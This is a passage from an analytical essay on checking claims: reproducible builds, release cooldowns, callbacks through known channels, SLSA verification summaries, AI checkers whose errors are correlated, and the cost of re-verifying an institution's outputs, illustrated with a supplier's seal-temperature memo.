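Someone independent can also rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the published package. SLSA recommends this as a complement to attestations. In the TanStack attack, a rebuilder with separate computers would have avoided the tampered cache and produced a clean package, and its difference from the published one would have exposed the attack.

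The comparison works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, tested this on Nix, a system designed to make builds repeatable. They rebuilt more than 709,000 packages from 2017 to 2023 and found that between 69% and 91% matched exactly, depending on the date of the collection. About 15% of the failures came from a harmless difference, a build date stored in the file. *Nix* (2026) reports their proposal that builders publish signed checksums, so a user's software can check a package against the result most builders got.

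Even at 91%, harmless mismatches would greatly outnumber attacks. If one package in 10,000 were malicious, only about one mismatch in 900 would come from an attack. A mismatch is a reason to look closer, and removing the harmless causes would make it a much better warning.

Rebuilding Tarn's program for choosing seals wouldn't reveal the wrong limit. The mistake is in the source code, so every rebuilder would reproduce it.

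### Waiting before adopting a new release

A user can also avoid some malicious releases by waiting before installing a new version. The malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting a week would have kept out 40 of the 41, compared with 36 for the one-day wait, so d is about 98% for a week and 88% for a day. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a similar result from the developer William Woodruff, who found that eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week.

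Few projects chose to delay updates when they had to opt in. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted a delay by the end of April 2026. In July, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced that the tool would wait three days by default. Security fixes are exempt, which avoids the most serious drawback of waiting.

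GitHub acknowledges in *The case for a cooldown* that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. Ordinary security flaws also take far longer to become known than malware. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports a median of about 71 months between the release of a vulnerable version and the publication of the flaw.

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* also raises a moral objection, arguing that people who wait are relying on others to install the malware first and suffer for it. It proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days, while scanners and volunteers examine it, before offering it to anyone. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds most new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing collection. A queue like this would also replace thousands of separate checks with one shared check.

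In carlana's forum thread about the essay, the developer who made the original case for waiting replied that users who wait rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. He pointed out that scanners had found recent attacks, such as the one on LiteLLM, so nobody had to fall victim first. This is a fair defence of waiting for software packages, but it wouldn't apply to Tarn's memo, because no industry scans companies' memos for mistakes and waiting a week would mostly mean waiting for another customer's seal to leak.

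### Calling back through a known channel

A customer who doubts the memo can check it by telephoning Tarn on a number from an old invoice, since a forger may have put his own number in the memo.

If the memo is genuine but unchecked, what she learns depends on what she asks. Someone at Tarn can truthfully confirm, without looking at the figure, that the company sent the memo. But if she asks which test record the 80 °C comes from, someone has to open the records to answer.

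In the inquiries into the Birmingham fan ban, the Dutch commanders could correct the police report's figures about their own operation, while the chief constable could only pass on advice that he hadn't tested. It helps to ask the person closest to the evidence, who may not be the most senior, and to check that the reply doesn't come from a support bot like Cursor's "Sam".

### Shared checks and Verification Summary Attestations

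A package may depend on hundreds of others, each with its own attestations, and SLSA accepts that few organisations can verify them all. Its answer is the *Verification Summary Attestation* (VSA), which lets one party do the work for many:

1. A verifier collects a package's attestations and compares them with a written policy, for example that a particular platform must have built the package.
2. It issues a signed statement with its own identity, the time, the policy and the result, "PASSED" or "FAILED". The statement also gives the SLSA level that the package reached, and can count how many of its components reached each level.
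3. A user's software checks that the statement concerns the right package and comes from a verifier the user accepts, then relies on the result.

The VSA also lets a company prove that its software passed verification without revealing its build process or suppliers. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes Macaron, a tool that issues VSAs partly so that users can store a result instead of repeating a resource-intensive check.

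All this saves a lot of work, but users have to trust the verifier. In the words of SLSA's *verification summary* specification, they can "simply trust that party's decision". The list of attestations that the verifier examined is optional, so a user may be unable to repeat the check. A stored result can also go out of date if someone discovers a problem later.

Users can read too much into the verifier's name. TanStack's malicious packages came from the expected project and platform, so a policy that checked only those would have passed them, while one that required Build Level 3 should have rejected them. Tarn's program could pass either policy even with the wrong temperature in it. If users took "PASSED" as a judgement on the program itself, they would be giving it authority inherited from the verifier's name.

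Tarn's 50 customers could share a check of the seal itself by paying a laboratory $200 to test it. But each of them would benefit from the result even without paying, so some may leave the bill to the others. A trade association or an insurer could collect the money. Tarn could also pay, but a laboratory that depends on Tarn for work may be reluctant to fail its seals.

Sharing also concentrates the risk. If the laboratory misses 20% of errors, there is a 1.4% chance (0.072 × 0.2) that all 50 customers rely on a wrong result and lose a total of $50,000. With 50 independent checks, the average loss would be the same, but some customers would probably find the error and could warn the rest. But those checks would cost $10,000 instead of $200, so a single good laboratory is better unless a simultaneous failure would be disastrous.

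### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

An AI system can check a document for a tiny fraction of what a person would charge. But its approval is less reliable if it makes the same mistakes as the system that wrote the document.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had made them. A model used to grade others overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

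Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Adjusting for question difficulty, as measured by a group of weaker models, barely changed the figure on this test.

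The researchers converted correlation into a number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three leading models, with a correlation of 0.56, were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5.

The number of independent judges measures how much independent information a group provides, not how accurate it is. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised that number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The mixed group did better on a second set of questions, about safety. Using a different type of AI may not remove shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the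 errors of specialised decision models also correlated with those of language models.

To see what this could mean for checking, suppose that a writer and a checker each make a mistake on 8% of claims, and that the checker catches every error it doesn't share. If their mistakes were independent, the checker would catch 92% of the writer's errors. If they shared errors 7.7 times as often, it would catch only about 38%. (The measured figure is for models judging answers, so the result for checking reports could be quite different.)

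The AI check could still be worth its cost. With an error rate of 7.2% and $1,000 at stake, it would save $27 on average by finding 38% of errors, and it might cost a dollar. The danger is that people treat it as a substitute for a better check. Passing the AI check would lower the chance of an error only from 7.2% to about 4.6%. With $10,000 at stake, a $200 check by a person who finds 80% of the remaining errors would still prevent about $370 in losses on average.

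An AI checker should do better with evidence that the writer didn't use or might have misread. Tarn could give a second model the test records and ask it for the seal's limit without showing it the memo. A program could then compare its answer with the memo's figure. The second model might still pick the wrong row, but it couldn't accept the memo's 80 just because it looked plausible.

### Does re-checking defeat the purpose of institutions?

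People rely on institutions so that they don't have to investigate everything themselves, and Hardwig thought they would be worse informed if they tried. A seal is of little use to a customer who has to test every one. On this view, re-verification gives up the main benefit of having organisations that people can trust.

The objection is right about checking everything. Suppose a reader uses all 1,000 of the invented organisation's outputs, and an error would cost her $10,000 in 50 of them and $1,000 in the rest. Checking them all would cost $200,000 and save about $83,500. Checking only the 50 important ones would cost $10,000 and save $28,800. She would still trust the organisation on the other 95% without checking them.

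The next user could accept all of the claims without checking them if she knew that somebody had vetted them, because even the important ones would then have an error rate of only 2%. Without that vetting, she loses the benefit of relying on the institution, though her own checks recover part of it.

A better objection is that re-verification makes the wrong people do the work. Tarn has the test records and could check its memo once. If 50 customers each pay $200 for a check, they spend $10,000 in total on checks that are worse than Tarn's would be, and small customers may not be able to afford one. Users' checks are a poor substitute for the producer's where the producer holds the evidence.

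The customer has to check even a perfectly vetted memo against her own conditions. Tarn can tell her that the seal withstands 60 °C, but she has to find out how hot her water gets.
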